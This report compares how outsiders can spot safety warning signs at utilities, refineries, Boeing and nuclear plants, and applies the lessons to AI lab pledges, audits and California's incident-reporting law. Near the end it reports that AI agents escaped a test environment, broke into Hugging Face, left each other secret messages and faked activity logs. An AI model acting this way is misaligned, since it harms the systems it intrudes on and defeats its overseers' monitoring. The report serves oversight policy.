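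The dispute over capital spending was harder to resolve. O'Loughlin claimed that PG&E had spent $275 million, or 82%, more than the CPUC had authorised for 2008 to 2010, which implies authorised spending of about $335 million and actual spending of about $610 million. Overland also put actual spending at $610 million, but thought the CPUC had authorised $662 million, about twice the amount implied by O'Loughlin's figures. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by Brattle, a consulting firm that also criticised the audit, maintains that PG&E spent at least as much as the CPUC had authorised.

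Both sides agreed that the business had been very profitable. The CPUC had set prices to give shareholders an annual return of about 11% on their investment, but they received more than 14% on average. Overland found that PG&E had collected $435 million more than it needed to earn the authorised return. Of this, $244 million came from revenue above the level the CPUC had expected. The remaining $191 million came from other causes, such as costs below the authorised level.

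PG&E's high profits make it hard to argue that the company lacked the money for more safety work. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), an office that represents customers before the CPUC, noted that PG&E had admitted receiving enough from customers to run the system safely. But the profits do not prove that PG&E neglected safety. Almost a third of the surplus arose in 2001, and part of it came from storing gas for customers.

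Overland also obtained internal documents, which the Division quoted in its brief. PG&E spent $19.8 million on maintenance projects in 2009 but budgeted $13.1 million for 2010. Staff warned that one of the cuts would lead to more unplanned equipment failures, and used the phrase "run to failure". In 2010 PG&E aimed to assess the condition of 215 miles of pipeline in populated or otherwise sensitive areas but assessed only 191.5.

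PG&E had also switched some pipelines from in-line inspection, which sends a device through the pipe, to a cheaper method that looks for corrosion on the outside. The Division said PG&E now admitted that an in-line inspection would have revealed the fatal defect in Line 132. A utility can therefore inspect every mile it promised and still miss the worst flaws, so outsiders need to know which inspection method it used, as well as how much it spent and how many miles it inspected. The Division argued that PG&E should pay for its own repairs and chose quotations that supported its case, but PG&E offered no testimony against the chapters of the audit that covered these budget cuts.

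Before the explosion, outsiders could have found the two requests for Line 132 and PG&E's description of the risk, but they could not have read the internal budgets or staff warnings. Overland assembled its 14-year comparison only after the explosion.

A second Overland audit, released in 2013, covered the smaller pipes that deliver gas to homes and businesses. PG&E had failed to use more than $50 million that it collected for those pipes between 1999 and 2010, according to the Associated Press' *Audit* (2013). Overland could not say exactly where the money went.

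### Why few people notice

The main weakness of rate cases as a source of warning signs is that a utility can lawfully change its plans after the CPUC sets its total revenue. PG&E left 33 planned projects undone in four years, and an outsider who raised the alarm over each one would often have been wrong. There is better reason for suspicion when a utility requests money for the same project in successive cases or underspends on safety for many years.

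The answer can also depend on which category of spending is examined. In 2009, PG&E spent $13.3 million on pipeline reliability projects, more than the $10.4 million it had forecast, even though it skipped the work on Line 132. But Overland found that PG&E's total capital spending on gas transmission and storage that year was $50 million below the authorised level.

A single rate case can produce thousands of pages. To discover the delay on Line 132, a reader had to find the project in the papers for one case and recognise it in the papers for the next. Few people have the time or knowledge to do that. Intervenors such as TURN do, but they are usually trying to keep bills down, so they may look for wasteful spending before they look for approved money that was never spent.

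The comparison may also come late. PG&E filed its application for 2027 onwards on 15 May 2025, according to the CPUC's *Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) GRC Proceedings (Phase I)*. The previous case covered 2023 to 2026, so PG&E could report on only two complete years of that period.

After San Bruno, the CPUC ordered PG&E to report on gas transmission safety twice a year. In one of these reports, PG&E said it had budgeted about $1.5 billion for gas transmission and storage in 2017 and spent $1.2 billion, which it described as in line with the funding the CPUC had approved. Outsiders could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether PG&E had underspent, depending on whether they compared its spending with its budget or with the approved amount.

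Even in 2026, the public cannot easily compare utilities' authorised and actual costs. The CPUC posts the four large utilities' authorised and actual rates of return, but not the differences between their authorised and actual costs, according to a draft of its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Revise the General Rate Case Plan*. The CPUC also has no standard for consistently reporting physical units, such as miles of gas pipe, alongside their cost. Sempra, which owns two other Californian utilities, delayed part of its rate case by failing to provide enough information on the units and unit costs of pipeline safety work authorised in its previous case.

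A 2024 state law, AB 2666, requires the CPUC to review which costs differed from the forecast after each general rate case. The commission opened a proceeding on 3 September 2026 to consider how to carry out this and other changes, according to the CPUC's *Energy General Rate Cases* (2026). If the proceeding produces a standard table of authorised and actual costs, outsiders will be able to see one without waiting for a disaster and a special audit.

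### OpenAI's 20% pledge

No regulator sets AI labs' prices, so labs don't have to justify their safety budgets in rate cases, and consumer groups can't question managers under oath about how they spent the previous budget. Anthropic's S-1 discloses research spending but not how much of it goes to safety. The nearest substitute is a lab's voluntary promise to devote a certain amount of money, staff or computing power to safety.

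OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

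Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for chips, and that its total allocation never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. One person told Fortune, as Quartz noted, that the company had never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI had also promised a share of only the computing it had secured by July 2023, but many people thought it meant a share of all its computing, which was growing quickly.

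Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year when it made the promise and 300 by the following spring. If the team received 1% to 2% of the larger amount, it had 3 to 6 units. The promise could have entitled it to very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Units due in a year |
|---|---|
| 5% a year of the original computing | 5 |
| 20% a year of the original computing | 20 |
| 20% of all current computing | 60 |

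On these invented figures, OpenAI might have kept its promise under the first reading, but it would have delivered less than a third of what it owed under the second and at most a tenth under the third. The rejected requests suggest that the team expected far more than it received. But the claims came from anonymous sources, and outsiders had no usage figures from OpenAI to check them against. In the Line 132 case, outsiders could at least read both of PG&E's requests.

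The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could still claim that safety work by other teams counts towards the 20%, and outsiders would have no way to check.

A later promise has similar gaps. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the non-profit foundation that controls it would commit $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against risks from AI. OpenAI gave no deadline and didn't say how the money would be split, so the foundation could spend almost all of it on medical research and still keep the promise.

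### Making a promise testable

Outsiders who want to test a promise of resources need to know the amount, the total it is measured against, the date and whether the company delivered. Suppose a lab promises to use 10% of its computing for safety research in 2027. If it uses 1,000 units that year, 400 for research and 600 to serve customers, the promise could mean 100 units (10% of all computing) or 40 (10% of research computing). The lab should say which total it means when it makes the promise.

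It should also say how it measures the amount. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so a lab that counted only chip-hours could keep its promise while giving the safety team its worst hardware. Counting the calculations each chip can perform would be harder to exploit. The lab could state its promise of money in dollars and its promise of staff as the number of people working full-time on safety at the end of each quarter.

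The promise needs a deadline for the work and another for publishing the results, for example the end of March 2028. The lab would report the total computing it used, the amount that went to safety and the projects it counted. If it had moved resources elsewhere, it could explain why before any accident, whereas PG&E explained its decision on Line 132 only after an explosion. An outside auditor could check the totals against the lab's records of who used which chips.

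The auditor would have more trouble deciding which projects belonged in the safety total. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but it may also make the model easier to sell, and the lab might have paid for that work anyway. A lab could raise its reported safety share by relabelling such projects as safety work. Outsiders could spot this only if the list of projects was detailed enough to show when the lab changed its definition.

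## Safety inspections and audits

Accounts and rate cases show what a company spent or promised to spend on safety, but somebody has to inspect its equipment to find out whether the equipment is safe. Government inspectors have done this for decades at refineries, aircraft factories, pipelines and nuclear plants. Outsiders can't join these inspections, so what they learn depends on how often the inspectors visit, what they check and how much they publish.

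### From the right of entry to a published finding

An inspector needs a legal right to enter a site and a written standard to compare it with. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, can arrive at a refinery unannounced and seek a warrant if the company refuses entry. Its process safety standard requires refineries, for example, to keep technical data on their instruments. If an inspector finds the data missing, OSHA may issue a citation, which names the broken rule, proposes a fine and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. OSHA then lists the inspection and any citations in a database on its website.

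A danger can go unrecorded at any step of the inspection process. An inspector can't cite a company for a danger that no rule covers. If inspectors never visit a company, the database shows no citations for it, and a reader may wrongly conclude that it passed inspection.

### OSHA at Texas City

OSHA's process safety standard took effect in 1992. The agency told its staff to enforce it mainly through planned, comprehensive inspections, in which a trained team checks a site's written safety programme, interviews workers and watches what happens in the plant. OSHA expected each inspection to take weeks or months.

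It carried out very few. The CSB counted nine by federal OSHA between 1995 and March 2005 in the industries that OSHA had singled out for their accident records. State agencies, which do OSHA's job in some states, carried out another 48. Those industries had 2,816 facilities, so at that pace the average facility would wait about five centuries for a visit:

2,816 facilities ÷ 57 inspections × 10.25 years ≈ 506 years

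None of the nine federal inspections was at a refinery. OSHA made one planned process safety visit to Texas City, in 1998, under a narrower local programme. Its other visits were unplanned, and unplanned inspections usually cover only the accident, complaint or referral that prompted them. The CSB's chair warned Congress in 2007 that without strong enforcement the process safety standard would become "essentially a voluntary program".

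OSHA lacked qualified people. An official in its Houston South office told the CSB that the country's only fully trained and experienced team worked there, and that it had three or four inspectors. Other regulators managed much more:

| Regulator | Sites | Planned inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | Refineries under its jurisdiction | None from 1995 to March 2005 |
| State of California | All refineries in the state | Every year |
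| Contra Costa County, California | 48 hazardous facilities | Every three years, by five engineers |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Nine refineries | Every year, taking 80 to 150 days each |

In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA cited the Texas City refinery for 85 serious or wilful violations and collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP more than $21 million. The refinery can't have deteriorated that much in so short a time. OSHA had issued few citations earlier largely because it had barely inspected the refinery, so an outsider who relied on them would have thought it much safer than it was.

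The same database could have given outsiders a better clue. The CSB took its inspection counts from OSHA's online records, so a patient journalist could probably have discovered before 2005 that federal inspectors were not making comprehensive planned visits to refineries. That was a warning sign about the whole industry, although it would not have singled out Texas City. The CSB later recommended a national inspection programme for refineries, and it accepted OSHA's response in 2015, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015).

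### Boeing's inspectors and the 2024 audit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has detailed standards for aircraft design and a legal right to inspect Boeing. But it doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees and manages their careers. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated much of the certification work to them, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the program involved in both crashes.

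An airline passenger could see that the FAA had certified the aircraft, but not which parts the FAA's own engineers had examined. Congress tightened the system in 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve each employee Boeing selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf, though these employees still work for Boeing.

After a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. Boeing failed on 33 of the 89 aspects of its production that the FAA examined, and Spirit failed seven of its 13 audits.

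The public learned these numbers from the press. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) named the broad areas where the agency had found problems: manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. The Associated Press reported that the FAA gave a summary of the findings to the two companies but not to the public. The New York Times then obtained the counts. Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) adds that the FAA declined to release more because its investigation was still open. The agency's administrator, Mike Whitaker, did say that the failures went beyond paperwork and included how tools were managed and the order in which workers did jobs.

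Boeing's 37% failure rate is hard to interpret because a misplaced tool and a missing bolt count equally. Outsiders also had no results from an identical audit in 2022 or 2023, so they couldn't tell whether Boeing's factory was getting worse. Fortune reported that Boeing promised to work with employees who had broken its procedures to make sure they understood their instructions, but outsiders had no later count to check whether this helped.

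The Transportation Department's inspector general published *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) in October, also too late to warn of the blowout. The audit concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective. Congress, the FAA and the inspector general had all received complaints about defects and undue pressure on production staff.

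### The pipe that nobody had to test

In San Bruno, the safety standard itself was incomplete. The CPUC enforces pipeline safety rules within the state, and its inspectors could examine PG&E's records and facilities. The rules required companies to test new pipe by filling it, usually with water, to a higher pressure than it would carry in use. But state and federal regulators had exempted pipes already in the ground, including the section of Line 132 PG&E had laid in 1956. The NTSB concluded that a pressure test would probably have exposed the defect.

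An inspector could therefore have found that PG&E complied with the testing rule while the dangerous weld stayed in service. PG&E's records also described the ruptured section as seamless pipe, when it had a welded seam. To find that error, an inspector would have had to compare the records with the pipe itself, not just check them against the rules.

The CPUC's process for punishing utilities was also slow. Until December 2011, its safety staff could not fine a gas utility themselves, so the commissioners had to open a formal case. Residents looking for fines would have found few, even if inspectors had found violations.

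### Colour ratings for nuclear reactors

PG&E also owns Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor nuclear plant on California's central coast. People who live near it can find out much more about its safety than the residents of San Bruno could about the gas pipeline there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and since 2000 it has published colour-coded results for every reactor.

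Some of the colours come from performance indicators, which the utility calculates every quarter and NRC inspectors check. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running:

rate = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

A reactor with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours. The limit for green is 3, so the indicator turns white, the next colour up. It turns yellow above 6 and red above 25.

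The NRC also gives a colour to each problem its inspectors find. For many technical problems, it estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
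| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC inspects plants with worse colour ratings more often, under a published schedule. An outsider can compare Diablo Canyon with other plants, follow it over several years and check whether the NRC responds as it said it would. An outsider could do none of this with the FAA's count of 33 failures at Boeing.

Even so, a serious fault may not show up in the colours. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's indicators had been green, but none measured corrosion of the lid, and the inspectors had not recognised its signs.

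### Access to AI labs in Europe, Britain and Washington

No AI regulator publishes anything like the NRC's ratings. The European Commission comes closest to having the NRC's legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American labs.

The Commission usually starts with an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers. It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the reply doesn't settle whether the company has complied, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or ask for the source code, so its experts may not need to visit the lab. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.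 For a lab with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

The Act is much vaguer about what developers must do than about the penalties. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail but leaves each lab to set many of its own risk limits. The public may see very little, because the Act protects trade secrets and doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its information requests, the replies or the results of an evaluation. Outsiders could easily take a lack of published findings as a sign of safety, as they could with OSHA's database.

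Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies whose staff know how to test models, but they rely on agreements with the labs, and a lab can decline to provide a model or limit the time for testing. Neither has a legal standard that a model must pass before release. They publish only some results, so outsiders can't assume that a model missing from those publications passed, or was even tested.

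### State audit laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

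But neither law requires an AI company to hire one, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Auditors can enter only if the lab invites them. The laws could still help outsiders tell which auditors are qualified. That will take time. Asianet Newsable gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register.

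Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models must have an independent audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's bill, also describes the Illinois bill.

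The law mainly requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework, which is a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore largely checks whether the lab has kept its own promises. A lab could pass every year with a weak framework or fail with a demanding one. The audit is still useful to outsiders, because they can read the framework but usually can't tell whether the lab follows it.

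Outsiders won't see the full audit report, which goes to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The lab publishes only a high-level summary. Suppose a lab promises to test every model before its staff use it, and the auditor finds that it tested nine out of ten but skipped the most powerful. The auditor should explain the omission in the full report if it was material, but the lab might say in its summary only that it had substantially complied, without mentioning the skipped model.

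### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

At the federal level, the labs have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives nobody a right to enter the labs. A lab can claim to have kept its word even if its auditor checks very little, and the public has no right to read the findings.

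In September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the lab, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This access would let the evaluators examine a model before its release, which members of the public can't do.

An embedded evaluator sounds much like the NRC's inspector at Diablo Canyon, but that inspector is a federal employee whom PG&E can't remove. In December 2026, embedded evaluation still depended on the labs' commitments, and no American law gave an evaluator the right to stay. To judge those commitments, outsiders need to know which models the evaluators can test, who pays them, and whether they can publish a criticism without the lab's approval. If an evaluator leaves early, the public should also learn why.

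### California's order and recommendations

California may make some of these promises legally binding. On 18 September, after AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Newsom ordered state officials and a group of experts to propose stronger laws within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that he asked them to consider placing a verification organisation on site at each frontier lab and having outsiders verify the documents that labs must already file. He also asked for advice on an emergency shut-off for models. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a shut-off.

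Newsom presented the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, and every large developer would have to accept independent testing during training, development and release. UA.News reported that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would add three things that California's current laws lack: compulsory access for independent testers, standards that the labs did not write, and regulators who read the full findings.

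The state could also order a lab to shut down a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the lab could challenge it in court. Officials would investigate after each order and update their safety guidance. Other proposals would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, make labs disclose how much computing power they use for this, and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

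None of this is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Even if the whole package becomes law, sending unredacted findings to regulators won't by itself inform the public. The FAA received full findings about Boeing's factory, but outsiders didn't learn the counts until a newspaper got them.

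### Flexible standards and the choice of auditor

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives good reason not to write detailed tests into law yet. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective methods, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. It favours letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, with government bodies able to verify it. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did the work before they moved.

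Business groups add that the auditing profession is not ready. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations called today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and asked for auditors with proper credentials and a duty to protect trade secrets. Their concern about secrecy is reasonable, because an auditor who examines a lab's defences against theft will learn how a thief might get in, and test results may show which safeguards against building a weapon don't work.

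But these arguments about what the auditor should test and publish don't explain why the lab should choose the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The market is tiny, and an auditor with five labs as equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them took offence and left.

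Listed companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But those firms follow established rules, a federal board inspects them, and investors can sue them. AI auditors have much less to fear from doing a bad job. The California report therefore recommends that the state license them and consider assigning them to labs, so that auditors could criticize a lab without worrying about losing its business.

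In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law requiring evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and suggested public or pooled funding to keep them independent. The evaluators would read the unredacted version of a lab's risk report and publish a review saying whether they agreed with it and whether the lab was right to black out parts of the public version. Because the evaluators would write this review themselves, it would give outsiders more than the summary in the Illinois law.

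Amodei also said that month that AI regulation should follow the example of the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. The 737 MAX is a reason to be careful with that comparison, because the FAA had that power over Boeing and still let the company's own employees do much of the checking. OSHA's inspectors were independent of BP but rarely visited, so independence alone isn't enough either. If California assigns auditors to labs, it could publish how many days they spend in each one, which models they test and how many serious problems remain unresolved, without revealing trade secrets.

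## Incident statistics

Outsiders can use incident counts to judge whether safety is getting worse, but they need to know how the company or regulator produced them. A count can cover the whole year, including days when no inspector visits, because the company has to record incidents as they happen.

### Six choices behind a count

Suppose a refinery pump catches fire and workers put it out within ten minutes, with no injuries. Whether an outsider learns of the fire depends first on how an incident is defined, and then on the reporting threshold. A count of injuries will leave the fire out, but a count of fires may include it. A rule that covers only fires causing at least $100,000 in damage would exclude this one if the damage came to $20,000.

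The rules must also set a deadline and say who has to report, whether the refinery's owner or the contractor who maintained the pump. To compare years or companies, an outsider also needs a denominator, the measure of activity that turns a count into an incident rate. Five fires at one refinery are a worse record than five fires across 20. Somebody also has to publish the result, since a regulator may have a good count that outsiders can't see.

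### A low injury rate at Texas City

American employers calculate their injury rate under OSHA's rules as the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked. Those cases are mainly injuries and illnesses that keep someone off work or need more than first aid. For example, an employer must record a cut that is closed with stitches, but usually doesn't have to record one that needs only an adhesive strip.

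A refinery whose employees work 4 million hours in a year and have 40 recordable injuries has a rate of 2.0. If it buys better gloves and repairs its handrails, and injuries fall to 20 the next year, the rate halves to 1.0. If a furnace also explodes that year but happens to injure nobody, the rate is still 1.0.

In March 2004, a year before the fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, another unit there exploded and burned. The accident caused about $30 million in damage but did not count toward the injury rate because nobody was hurt. The CSB found that the refinery's unplanned releases rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. It also counted 23 deaths at the site in the 30 years before the 2005 explosion, three of them in 2004.

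A local reporter could have used old newspapers to count the deaths. The number of releases was a better warning sign because there were enough of them to show a trend, but that number was in BP's internal records.

A company's injury figures can also leave out contractors. Under OSHA's rules, a company records a contractor's injury only if it supervises that person day to day. Otherwise, the contractor's employer records it. The 15 people who died in 2005 were all contractors, so their deaths might not have appeared in the figures BP kept for OSHA.

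After the explosion, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken its improving injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable. It found serious weaknesses at all five. BP's managers misread the injury rates even though they had much better access to information than any outsider.

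OSHA now posts yearly injury totals and hours worked for many individual workplaces online, so anyone can calculate their injury rates. These rates are useful to someone choosing an employer, but not to a neighbour who wants to know whether a refinery might explode.

### Counting releases by severity

The industry standard that followed the CSB's recommendation, API RP 754, counts releases of material instead of injuries. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, publishes it, and companies follow it voluntarily. A release from a pipe or vessel belongs in Tier 1, the most serious of four tiers, if it has any one of several consequences, including a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, an official order to evacuate or shelter, or a fire or explosion that costs at least $100,000.

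A large enough release counts as a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event even if it does no damage. For a flammable gas released outdoors, the threshold is 500 kilograms within an hour for Tier 1 and 50 kilograms for Tier 2. The March 2004 fire at Texas City would have been a Tier 1 event, and several of the earlier releases from the stack that later overflowed probably would have been too. An outsider who saw those counts would have had a reason to worry, which the injury rate did not provide.

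Companies calculate a Tier 1 rate with the same 200,000-hour formula, including contractors' hours:

3 Tier 1 events × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000 hours = 0.15

A rate based on hours worked can mislead, because it goes up when a refinery installs automatic valves and employs fewer people, even if no more gas escapes. A single site also usually has few Tier 1 events, so a rise from one to two may be chance. Tier 2 events happen more often and can show a trend sooner.

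The standard also scores the severity of Tier 1 events, from 1 to 27 points in each category of harm. The scores help show when a company is having fewer but worse accidents. BP now publishes its yearly totals for Tiers 1 and 2, but the neighbours of one refinery can't tell from company-wide totals whether most of the events happened there.

### Aircraft faults and pipeline accidents

Outsiders can see more detail about individual machines in aviation. American airlines must report specified faults, such as cracks, fires and engine failures, to the FAA within 96 hours. Anyone can search these service difficulty reports by aircraft type and part. Airlines also report how much they fly, so readers can calculate the number of reported faults per 10,000 flights.

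NASA runs a separate system in which pilots and mechanics can report problems confidentially, and it publishes the reports without names. After the second 737 MAX crash, The Dallas Morning News searched this database and found reports from American pilots that the aircraft's nose had dropped soon after they switched on the autopilot. One captain also complained that the flight manual was inadequate. But MCAS, the program involved in the crashes, operates only when the autopilot is off, so the nose drops probably had a different cause. An outsider who read the reports before the second crash would have had good reason to question the MAX's safety, but might have suspected the wrong system.

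In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA staff combined an accident count with a measure of how much the fleet flew. They estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

Pipeline operators report accidents to the federal pipeline regulator, which posts the data online. When Line 132 exploded in San Bruno in 2010, a gas release generally counted as an incident if it caused a death, a hospital stay or at least $50,000 in damage. Operators also report their miles of pipe each year, so outsiders can calculate incidents per 1,000 miles and compare PG&E with other companies.

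The federal reporting threshold limited what outsiders could learn. In 1988, PG&E repaired a leak in a welded seam on Line 132, about nine miles from where a defect later caused an explosion that killed eight people. The leak was the most relevant precedent for that defect, but it was probably too small to qualify as a federal incident. A low threshold would have produced thousands of reports of trivial leaks, and someone would have had to notice that this one involved a seam.

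### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's AI law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out four kinds of incident. Three of them require somebody or something to have come to harm:

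| What happens | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

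A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

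A lab would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights under the first category if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with the model. The law's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts that cause property damage. That definition determines which employees the law protects and does not change what labs must report.

A lab must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the lab finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the report, the lab has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model. The lab doesn't have to disclose how much people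 had used the model.

The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Internal use and the annual summary

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could reveal danger before a model's release, when outsiders can't test it. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a lab that did fewer assessments would have less to send.

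Outsiders can't read the incident reports or the summaries because SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. Members of the public can submit their own incident reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If a report covered three incidents, an outsider couldn't tell whether they happened at one lab or three, or which labs to worry about. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

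Some of this secrecy is sensible. A report on how an agent broke into a company might help someone else do the same, and labs may be more candid if their rivals can't read their reports. NASA also protects pilots to encourage candor, but it publishes the substance of their reports. California could similarly describe each incident without naming the lab, though there are so few labs that readers might guess which one was involved.

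### The Hugging Face breach

The law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the office also said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

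*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checked the breach against the four categories and reached a more cautious conclusion. The three that require harm did not apply. The fourth involves deception, and the agents might have deceived OpenAI during a test designed to measure their hacking ability, not deception. But that category also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it was hard to argue that a breach with no injuries and little financial damage demonstrated one.

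They wrote this in July, before METR reported in late August that the agents involved in the breach had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the case for deception much stronger than when the state official spoke. The argument over catastrophic risk remains, and a lab can reasonably disagree with the state about what an event demonstrates. A rule that depends on such a judgement will produce an unreliable count, because two labs could treat the same event differently.

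About 700 agents joined the attack, so a register could list it as one incident or 700. Listing it as one is more natural, but an outsider who sees "one incident" in an annual summary can't distinguish this attack from one by a single agent.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models got into other organisations' systems. None of these triggered SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's first annual summary could therefore omit the best-known AI incidents of 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the summary shows zero incidents, outsiders won't know whether nothing serious happened, the events fell below the threshold or the labs failed to report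 them.

### How the threshold rose, and proposals to lower it

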